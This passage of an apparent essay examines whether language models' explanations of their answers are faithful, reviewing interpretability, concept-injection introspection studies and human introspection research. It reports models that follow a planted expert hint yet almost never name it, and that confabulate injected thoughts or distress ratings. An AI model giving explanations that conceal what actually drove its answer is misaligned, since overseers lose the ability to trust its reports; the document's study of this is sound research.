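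Examiners would still need access to the weights, which the leading companies rarely give to outsiders. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside those companies knows whether the findings apply to their models, though some probably do, and adds that one purpose of the field was to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. Researchers base a neuron's description on the text they happened to use, so it may be inaccurate for the unfamiliar questions an examiner would most like to ask.

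### When several mechanisms fit

Even if researchers could read every part of a network, more than one account of the whole could still fit the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival accounts in networks small enough that they could list every account. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or checking for "A alone" and "B alone" and accepting either.

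| A | B | At least one | Both | A alone | B alone | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking inside the network may not show which of the two methods it uses, even though their intermediate steps differ, because activations can fall between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is true, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are. A researcher who counts any activation above 0.25 as "yes" will conclude that the neuron detects whether at least one input is true, while a researcher who sets the threshold at 0.75 will conclude that it detects whether both are.

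Méloux and colleagues found 85 different parts of this network that computed the right answer on their own. These parts had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The researchers also started with two candidate methods and searched for places in the network that could be carrying them out. They found 159 matches, including some for each method. In every match, changing the intermediate steps had exactly the effect that the method implied, so even perfect results from interventions did not identify a single mechanism.

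The problem got worse as networks grew, with the median number of interpretations rising from 38 at two neurons per layer to 910,000 at five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the problem somewhat, which may be encouraging because language models perform many tasks.

These are toy networks, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Exclusive or has only four cases, compared with ten thousand for two-digit addition, so it provides very little evidence for separating the candidates. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. They found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

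One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it predicts what the network will do, including when somebody changes its activations. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Mechanics is still useful, and an engineer who wants to correct a model's mistakes can likewise use an explanation that isn't unique.

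The reply also works quite well for an examiner, who only has to decide whether the machine's own explanation is acceptable, not find the one true account. The examiner can look for an intervention for which that explanation and its rivals predict different results. If no possible intervention could distinguish two explanations, it is hard to see why the machine should fail for giving one of them. In practice, though, researchers perform only a few interventions, and these may not include one that would do so.

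When researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's output changed from 1995 to 1998, as the two-route account implies. But a model that carried would have made the same change, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1 and differ only in the last digit. The result confirms that the feature controls the last digit but doesn't show whether the model carries.

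A better test is to replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2, which add up to 3 with no carry. If the model carries, its answer to 36 + 59 should now be 83, because the tens digit loses the extra 1. If it combines a separate rough total with a last digit, the answer should be 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92. Ordinary sums can't distinguish the two accounts because both predict the same answer.

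Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the field needs a more rigorous procedure for inferring a network's mechanism from observations inside it. An examiner would also need a rule for judging accounts that are partly right. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises a standard definition under which an explanation either matches the network or does not, and suggests measuring how far apart they are. The model's account of 36 + 59 is wrong under the strict definition, but a graded one would give it some credit for the last digit, and the examiner would have to decide how much to deduct for describing carrying that did not happen.

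## Does the explanation draw on the process that gave the answer?

A language model's explanation of an answer comes from a new computation, but that computation can use attention to draw on some intermediate results stored for each earlier token. A model asked why it picked (B) could therefore use the states that led to that choice. It could also ignore them and infer a likely reason from the text of the conversation, as anyone who read it could.

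Barez and colleagues call the more hopeful possibility the privileged access hypothesis. It holds that a suitably prompted model can reach internal variables and intermediate results that an outsider could not reliably recover from the model's behaviour. If the hypothesis is false, asking a model about itself has no advantage over asking another model that has read the same conversation.

To test whether an explanation draws on the process that gave the answer, researchers have to change something inside the network, keep the text the same and see whether the explanation changes. Reading more conversations is not enough. Suppose a prompt says that an expert favours (B), the model picks (B), and its explanation doesn't mention the expert. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that two accounts fit equally well. The computation behind the explanation may never have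 used the expert's opinion, or it may have used the opinion without naming it. A mention of the expert would also be inconclusive, because the model can reread the opinion in the prompt.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models notice when somebody changes their activations. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. These include being accurate and depending causally on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a neural network is right, but it learned this in training and would write the same thing whatever its activations were. The causal dependence must also run inside the network, so a report doesn't count if the model rereads its own output, sees that it keeps writing about bread, and concludes that it is thinking about bread.

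The last condition is that the model must register that it is in the state before it reports it. If researchers stimulate a network so that "love" becomes a likely word, and then ask what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word is now the likeliest. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an injected thought, a question that "love" does not answer. The experiment works like this:

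1. The researcher records the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtracts its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference, v, is a pattern that represents bread.
2. A prompt tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and that they will do so on some trials but not others.
3. The researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, the researcher adds the pattern to the activations h at one layer, with a strength α, so that h′ = h + αv.
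4. A trial succeeds if the reply makes sense, reports an injected thought before using the word, and names the right concept.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. The ordinary Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain its successes.

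Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. The experiment can verify only that the model detected a concept and named it correctly, so other details in a successful reply, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", may be invented. Lindsey adds that concepts are never injected in training or ordinary use, that the mechanism could be shallow, and that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the last of the four conditions.

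In another experiment, the task was closer to explaining a past answer. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated prompt, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey injected the bread pattern into the activations that came before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The text of the conversation is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the stored activations.

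This is good evidence that a model's account of an earlier output can depend on the model's states before that output. But the account was false, since Lindsey had written "bread", so a model can draw on its earlier states and still be wrong about what produced the output.

### The signal behind a "no"

A model that denies noticing an injected concept may still have detected it. In *Latent Introspection* (February 2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, while it processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They removed the concept before asking whether the model had noticed an injection, so it could detect the injection only from the results it had stored. They measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

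With no further information, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone who read only the model's answers would have concluded that it did not detect the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a network can draw on stored results. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

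They also looked for the signal inside the network with the logit lens. This applies the network's final step to an earlier layer to show which word would rank highest if the network stopped there. After an injection, "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identifies a mechanism in another open model, Gemma 3 27B, that may explain the late drop. Some features shortly after the injected layer respond to the disturbance and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise push the model towards "no". When the researchers removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to refuse requests also taught them to deny having thoughts. If so, a model's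 denial is partly a learned way of talking, and an examiner cannot take it as a report of what is happening inside the network.

The "yes" answers need careful interpretation too. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections barely changed answers to plain factual questions, but shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on questions that tend to confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, the probability shifted more on these questions than on the question about injection.

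The model also did not need to be told how detection could work. Its best accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, preceded by meaningless filler text. The explanatory document even lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, from 75% to 38%. An examiner who asked different models the same question would partly measure how well the wording suited each of them.

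### Noticing without knowing what

To explain an answer, a model has to identify what influenced that answer, not just notice that something is unusual. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that models detect an intervention far more reliably than they identify it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of usable trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. There were no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

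Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance and then makes up the content. If it were reading the injected pattern, its wrong guesses should at least resemble the right answer. They attribute most of its correct answers to the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to say the injected word whether or not it has recognised anything. Correct answers became much rarer when they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, which supports this explanation.

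This also bears on the Qwen2.5 study, in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had the model pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, it almost always recognised "programming" and was right about "death" 89% of the time, but it never recognised "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the method does not clearly separate recognising a concept from being more inclined to say it.

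Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen absurd questions during injections. At one of the settings where it seemed most introspective, in 29% of trials it answered that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported thoughts injected into itself more often than it gave either absurd answer, so some of the effect remains, but much less than a comparison with trials without injections would suggest.

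Small models may have no ability to detect injections once a bias towards answering yes is accounted for. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more inclined to say yes regardless of the question. The effect on questions about injection had a correlation of 0.999 with the effect on factual questions whose answer was no. A better test is to disturb one of several sentences and ask the model which one, because a bias towards yes doesn't help it answer. On this and a similar test, models with a billion weights did no better than chance, and the ability appeared reliably at two to three billion.

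In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models detect injections specifically or just notice that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they only had to distinguish injections from untouched trials. But both often labelled the obsession prompts as injections, and they could not separate the two even when "the text was manipulated" was offered as an answer.

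Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires the network to represent its own states, not just respond to them. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The rule would be reliable and its output would depend causally on the activations, but it would not be monitoring them in any interesting sense.

An explanation can be faithful without meeting so high a standard. If a model says it chose (B) because of the expert, the explanation is faithful if the expert's opinion did lead to (B) and the model would have given a different account if something else had. The network doesn't also have to represent itself as having been influenced. The finding about apples is more damaging to an explanation requirement, because an examiner who asks for a reason needs the right one.

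### Ratings that follow a tool's description

Models also describe their states without being told about injections, and those descriptions can follow a prompt's wording more closely than the facts. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (March 2026), Szeider gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task. Each had to submit data until a program accepted it, but the program rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time. With every action, the model had to describe its state and rate its distress from 1 to 7.

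The models could also use a tool that claimed to clear built-up strain and return their processing to a neutral state, but it only sent back a message saying the reset was complete. Szeider reasoned that a faithful report should be semantically invariant, meaning it should stay the same if the wording changes but the situation doesn't.

None of the 200 runs succeeded at the task, but reported distress fell by an average of 1.17 points after a model used the tool. In one case Claude went from "frustrated" (a rating of 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (3). A tool that only checked the system's status had a smaller effect on every model and none on Claude.

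Szeider then kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, and ratings fell just as much. The description therefore caused most of the drop. An instruction to ignore such language and rate only progress on the task failed to remove the effect in two of the four models.

Some of the drop may come from when models use the soothing tool. Its description suggests using it when they notice strain, so they will tend to use it after an unusually high rating, and the next rating would often be lower anyway. The status tool's description has no such suggestion, so comparing the two tools doesn't remove this bias. The bias can't explain the whole drop, though, because ratings were also lower over whole sessions when the soothing tool was available.

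The experiment keeps the task the same, but the model's activations change whenever it reads new text. Szeider accepts that the ratings might track some internal state that soothing words alter. They would still be useless as evidence of how the task was going. If an examiner asks a model how confident it is or how well it is doing, the reply may depend on how somebody described the tools.

### A cause known in advance

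In a September study, Eftekharizadeh added a hint to 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The hint was a sentence stating that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was the answer. The three main models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often than they did on the same questions without the hint.

The models then had to complete a sentence beginning "Why did you choose (X)? Because". They hardly ever mentioned the expert.

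| Model | Effect of the expert's opinion on answers | Explanations that attribute the answer to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68 points | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 points | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 points | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 30 points | 1.8% or less |

Even the 6.4% overstates how often the explanations acknowledged the expert's influence. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 17% of explanations when it had resisted the suggestion, but in only 3% when it had followed the suggestion. The explanations were limited to 48 tokens, which leaves little room for a full account, but a search of all 8,464 found only seven that had stopped just before naming the expert.

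Eftekharizadeh then looked for signs that the network was using the expert's opinion without mentioning it. The chosen answer stayed fixed at X, while the expert favoured either X or another wrong option. The question was whether this difference affected the network through its internal states as it was about to write the explanation. Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence for such a claim, and Eftekharizadeh paired each with a control:

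- **Attribution** looks for a few parts of the network that carry most of the effect. The control is a random set of similar parts. On the deciding check, the best parts carried 1.85 times as much as the random ones, short of the factor of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance.
- **Transport** copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explains it. This moved the network's output by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying from a run in which the expert had favoured a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all the effect therefore came from inserting foreign activations, whichever opinion they carried.
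- **Recovery** looks for a direction in the activations that reveals which option the expert named, then erases it to see whether the explanation changes. The control erases a direction found by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that say which option the expert named.

The recovery method gave the most tempting result. The expert's choice was easy to read from the activations: the fitted model accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation it was meant to predict. If v is the direction and h the activations, erasing the direction replaces h with

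h − (h·v)v.

In Llama-3.2-3B, this moved the network's predictions for the first word of the explanation 0.28% as far as actually changing the expert's opinion would have. The effect was statistically clear and larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. A researcher who had used only the random direction as a control could have reported that the explanation drew on the expert's opinion.

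The scrambled direction, however, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that the ratio

R = |effect of scrambled direction| / |effect of real direction|

must be reliably below 0.5. Most of the effect evidently came from the procedure for finding and erasing a direction, and did not depend on what the expert had said. In Qwen3-1.7B there was no detectable effect to explain, and in Qwen3-8B the effect was about a hundredth of one per cent.

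A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass. In this test, Eftekharizadeh replaced the direction's value with the one it would have had under the other opinion, instead of erasing it. The predictions moved by about 0.05% of the full distance, clearly more than under either control. But the real edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one, and a larger edit may move the output more regardless of what it represents. The design has another limitation for all four models, because changing which option the expert favours also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer. The network might be responding to that agreement.

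Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with these reservations and concludes that causal access is "not established". The recovery tests don't justify the stronger claim that it is absent. Each edit changed one direction at a single token and layer, in models with at most eight billion weights. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the expert's opinion was easiest to read, as early as layer 2, but the network may use the opinion elsewhere. The expert's sentence also stayed in the prompt, so the network could have read it again after the edit.

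The same point would make a correct explanation harder to interpret. If a model mentions the expert because it rereads the prompt and correctly infers that the opinion affected its answer, an outsider could have made the same inference. An examiner might accept that when the cause is visible in the prompt. But rereading the prompt fails when the cause is an association learned in training or an unwritten intermediate result, as in the addition example.

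### Training models to describe themselves

If models seldom describe their own computations well, developers could train them to do so. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of answers about what happens inside a model, then trained models to give those answers. To test whether a model has privileged access to its own computations, they also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Karvonen and colleagues later repeated this comparison.

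One task was to predict what Qwen3-8B would say if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a different sentence. Another was to predict its answer to a multiple-choice question after they removed a hint. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right.

| Predictor | After replacing activations | After removing a hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
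| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Training made a large difference, and Qwen predicted its own answers better than Llama predicted them. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But a model asked what it would answer without a hint can just answer the question without the hint. Qwen is better than Llama at giving Qwen's answers, and it can do so without access to the states behind its earlier answer. Singh and colleagues likewise say that an earlier self-prediction experiment is consistent with a model simulating its own computation. Such simulation would still give the model an advantage over outsiders in predicting its next answer, but it would not be a memory of how it reached the last one.

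In a third task, Li and colleagues gave models an internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B and asked what kind of text activates it. On these features, Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70, and Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the Llama family, scored 77. A model whose activations resemble the target's can apparently explain them as well as the target can, so the skill seems to depend more on that resemblance than on introspection. Li and colleagues also found that the more similar two models' activations were, the better one tended to explain the other. They warn that people should check such self-descriptions by other methods when much depends on them.

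Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage in self-training, but they used a much wider range of behaviour. Their questions concerned edits to real users' prompts, where a model can't find the answer just by picking an option again. That may be why they didn't see the advantage that Li and colleagues found. The training taught the models something general, since it also improved their predictions about planted hints, which were absent from the training. But the trained models only approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without access to the trained models' activations.

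Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. Such errors are worse for an examiner than vagueness, because they make an explanation more plausible but no more faithful.

Access to the activations might not be enough. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's activations, one of them based on sparse autoencoders, and asked it to predict the effects of edits. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. When they checked one tool on edits that did change the behaviour, its output included that link for only 0.6% of them. Better tools might find the link, or it might lie in the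 weights rather than the activations.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making agreement between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour a general aim of training. Alongside the usual objective L, the developer would maximise a score φ that is higher when the two agree:

L + λ × (average of φ).

λ sets how much agreement matters. Training can raise φ by correcting the descriptions or by changing the behaviour to fit them. Pres and colleagues see uses for both, but only correcting the descriptions makes the model better at reporting what it already does. If a model wrongly claims to have ignored an expert, and developers then train it to ignore experts, its claim about the earlier answer is still false, even though it will be true of the next one.

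In one case, training seems to have let a model report information it already had. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* added the same trained pattern to Gemma's activations on every trial. For concepts not included in the training, detection of injected concepts rose by 75 percentage points, and the share of trials in which the model also named the concept rose by 55 points, without more false alarms. A fixed pattern contains no information about which concept the researchers injected, so the network must already have had that information in a usable form. This does not show that the model recognises the concept in any richer sense, because the injection still makes the concept's word easier to say.

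Nobody has yet shown the same for reasons behind ordinary answers. Researchers could test this by training a model to explain its answers, then changing an internal state known to have influenced one of them while leaving the conversation unchanged. The model's explanation would change to match if training had given it access to such states, but would stay the same if the model had only become better at guessing from the conversation.

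## Do people meet the same standard?

Requiring an intelligent machine to explain how it reached its answers raises the question of whether intelligent people can do the same. Psychologists began testing this in people decades before language models existed, using a method similar to planting a hint in a model's prompt.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether it had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

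Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have been embarrassed to admit to such a silly reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that position was a cause of the decision process, not part of the process that people could observe. A shopper might look at the pairs from left to right, feel that the last was the sheerest, and describe that comparison accurately without knowing that the order had influenced it. This is a fair defence of introspection, but the shopper would still fail an explanation requirement, because the account leaves out what decided the answer, like a chain of thought that omits a planted hint.

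People can also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the pairs as a reason, preferring explanations like "My mother uses Tide". When asked directly, about a third said that the pairs had probably affected them. For one answer, the students who said this outnumbered those actually influenced by more than two to one, by Nisbett and Wilson's estimate.

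Nisbett and Wilson propose that people usually explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, not by remembering what happened. Much of their sense of what is plausible comes from a shared culture. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may simply know that people enjoy parties for that reason. Such an explanation will be right when the obvious cause is also the real one.

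To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave participants a job applicant's file and varied five facts about her, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had not seen the file predicted the effects from a one-line description of each fact. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

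| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that credentials count, but so were the observers. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Researchers have since applied this standard to language models, as in an experiment that *Self-Interpretability* (2025) cites.

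The experiment is weaker evidence than the table makes it seem. Each correlation covers only five facts, so the low ones are imprecise. The real effects are differences between the average ratings of groups that read different versions of the file. Each participant also read only one version, so nobody could have remembered how they would have rated the applicant if, for example, she hadn't spilled the coffee.

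### Explaining a choice one did not make

A trick with photographs avoids this problem, because the researchers know what each person chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the fifteen pairs each person saw, he used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead.

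People noticed only 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. Even when the researchers questioned them at the end and counted every possible sign of detection, the figure was no more than 26%. People did not notice more switches when the two faces were less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a switch.

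Most people easily explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons applied only to the new photograph, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman now in front of them. Other reasons must have come from the original choice, as when somebody looking at a solemn face said they had chosen it for its smile. Independent raters found explanations after a switch as detailed, emotional and confident as the ordinary ones, so a judge who only listened could not have told them apart.

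This shows that a person can sincerely give a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with the actual choice, but not that ordinary explanations are false too. Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility as a radical reading, but an explanation from memory and a made-up one can sound equally good.

Split-brain patients provide an even clearer case. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to only the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to only the right half. When he chose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left half controls, and to a shovel with his left. The left half also controlled his speech, but it had not seen the snow. When the researchers asked about the shovel,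 he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. The case shows how readily a person can invent a reason, but few people have had this operation, so it doesn't show how often most of us do this.

### Reports made while thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report their thoughts accurately while thinking aloud or immediately afterwards. A person who thinks aloud reports what is in short-term memory, the small amount of information they are attending to at that moment. Errors arise when researchers ask about something the person never attended to, or wait until the memory has gone, because the person then has to infer an answer.

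One experiment seemed to show that even reports made during a task were wrong. Participants sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, participants placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a suitable rule only 48.4% of the time, as if they knew more than they could say. But somebody who doesn't know the rule will still pick the right pile half the time. If k is the share of cards for which participants knew the answer, then

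k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718,

which gives k = 0.436. Participants therefore stated a suitable rule at least as often as they knew where the card went. When other researchers repeated the experiment, participants put the card where their stated rule implied on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon also reinterpret a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson had used to support their view. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned his hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who didn't mention it said the idea came to them in a single step, while everyone who described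 several steps did mention it. On this view, people reported the hint if they had consciously used it.

But Maier had also shown some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. Ericsson and Simon can give the same explanation as Nisbett and Wilson, that these people had no memory of the real cause and so inferred one. The two sides disagree more about how typical such experiments are than about what happened in them. People sorting cards by a rule keep that rule in mind, but they can like a face without using any rule.

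Better questions can help even when people are choosing between faces. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students. After one of the three switches, the interviewer gave the photograph back face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student to relive the choice. She asked what they had looked at first and what had happened next, without suggesting answers. She never asked why they had chosen the face, because that invites justifications. After these interviews, students detected 20 of 25 switches, compared with 16 of 48 without an interview.

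Only 8 of the 20 detections came as soon as the student turned the photograph over. The rest came during later questioning, some after the researchers had revealed the trick. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been switched. A student who detects a switch has remembered which face they chose, but may not know why they chose it.

The best evidence that people can know why they choose as they do comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In five studies, participants chose between options, like rental homes, that differed in several ways, and then reported how they had decided. The researchers used computer models to infer each person's method from their choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but many people described their method very accurately. Morris and colleagues also report that participants were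 more accurate than informed observers, which is the standard Nisbett and Wilson set.

People can often explain a deliberate comparison well, especially if someone asks promptly and carefully. They are much worse at explaining quick impressions and influences they had no reason to suspect. An examiner who demanded a faithful explanation of every answer would eventually fail most people.

### Skills without words

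Practice can make people worse at explaining what they do, because an expert may no longer go through the steps that a beginner can report. In one study that Ericsson and Simon discuss, participants learned pairs of words more easily if they had already learned a third word that linked the two. Most said that they had used the linking word. Participants who practised the pairs for ten more rounds mentioned it significantly less often, probably because the answer now came to mind directly.

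Chess grandmasters also tend not to say what led them to a move they immediately recognise as right. A beginner can say that he moved his knight because a pawn was attacking it. An examiner who required an account of the process could pass the beginner and fail the grandmaster on the moves that show the greatest skill. The grandmaster might also fail Michie's ultra-strong criterion, because a pupil learns little from hearing that a move looked right.

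Some experts can explain their judgements because they learned the explanations in training. Nisbett and Wilson found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had at least some idea of how much weight they gave to different facts when making a diagnosis or assessing a share. They suggest that these professionals were remembering rules from their training, and could have stated the same weights before looking at any cases. An explanation requirement would favour skills taught from textbooks over skills acquired by practice.

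Experts find it much easier to justify their answers than to explain how they reached them. A chess grandmaster who can't say how he found a move can usually show why it wins. But for some abilities, people can't give a useful justification either. Someone who recognises an old friend in a crowd can only say that it looks like her, and we judge the ability by whether the identification is correct.

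### The double-standard argument

These findings support an argument that explanation requirements are unfair to machines:

1. Intelligent people often cannot say faithfully how they reached an answer.
2. We do not conclude from this that they lack intelligence.
3. We should therefore not conclude it about a machine for the same reason, unless some relevant difference justifies treating it differently.

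The best-known version is about trust. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Psychologists have found some support for this. According to Emma Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think unexplained decisions bother us more when they come from algorithms than from judges or doctors because we wrongly believe we understand how people decide.

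The double-standard argument works only against a demand that machines explain how they reached their answers. Asking a machine to justify its answers is not a double standard, because examiners ask the same of students. The first premise only has to be that people sometimes fail to explain their decisions without this counting against their intelligence, and there are many such cases. It would be wrong to say that people are always as opaque as a neural network, because they sometimes explain their decisions very well.

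One reply is that we know what kind of mind a person has. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but says that the hidden parts of a machine's reasoning may be more dangerous. Human thinking is stable and much the same from person to person, so we have a fair idea of what it will not lead to, even if we can't see how it works. AI systems change quickly and differ from each other, and a plausible explanation could conceal a process that no person would use.

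This is a good reason to be more careful about trusting machines, although a single model with fixed weights is more stable than Hill suggests. Developers can run it on the same case a thousand times, which nobody can do with a doctor. The reply also has some force in a test of intelligence, where an examiner may need more evidence about a machine than about a person. We have plenty of other evidence that an inarticulate grandmaster can think, whereas a machine's good answers might come from a process we would not call thinking. But the extra evidence could come from harder questions or from interpretability, so the reply does not justify failing a machine just because it cannot describe its process.

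Another reply is that people can be held to account. A doctor who gives a bad reason may have to defend it before colleagues or in court. Stating a reason also commits a person to it, since others will object if she ignores it in the next case. People may even come to fit their mistaken explanations, so that a false account of one choice is a fair guide to the next. Johansson and colleagues mention later work in which being given the wrong photograph changed people's preferences afterwards. GPT-5.2 showed no such commitment in its two decisions about the car.

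Accountability is relevant to trust but not to intelligence, since a castaway who answers to nobody is as intelligent as she was before the shipwreck. Even for trust, accountability supports stricter rules for algorithms only in some settings. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in just two kinds of situation.

People's failures matter even though the test is meant to certify machines, not people. We already know that people are intelligent, so their results are the only available check on whether the test detects intelligence. Doctors try a new blood test on patients known to have the disease, and if it misses most of them, a negative result is weak evidence that a patient doesn't have it.

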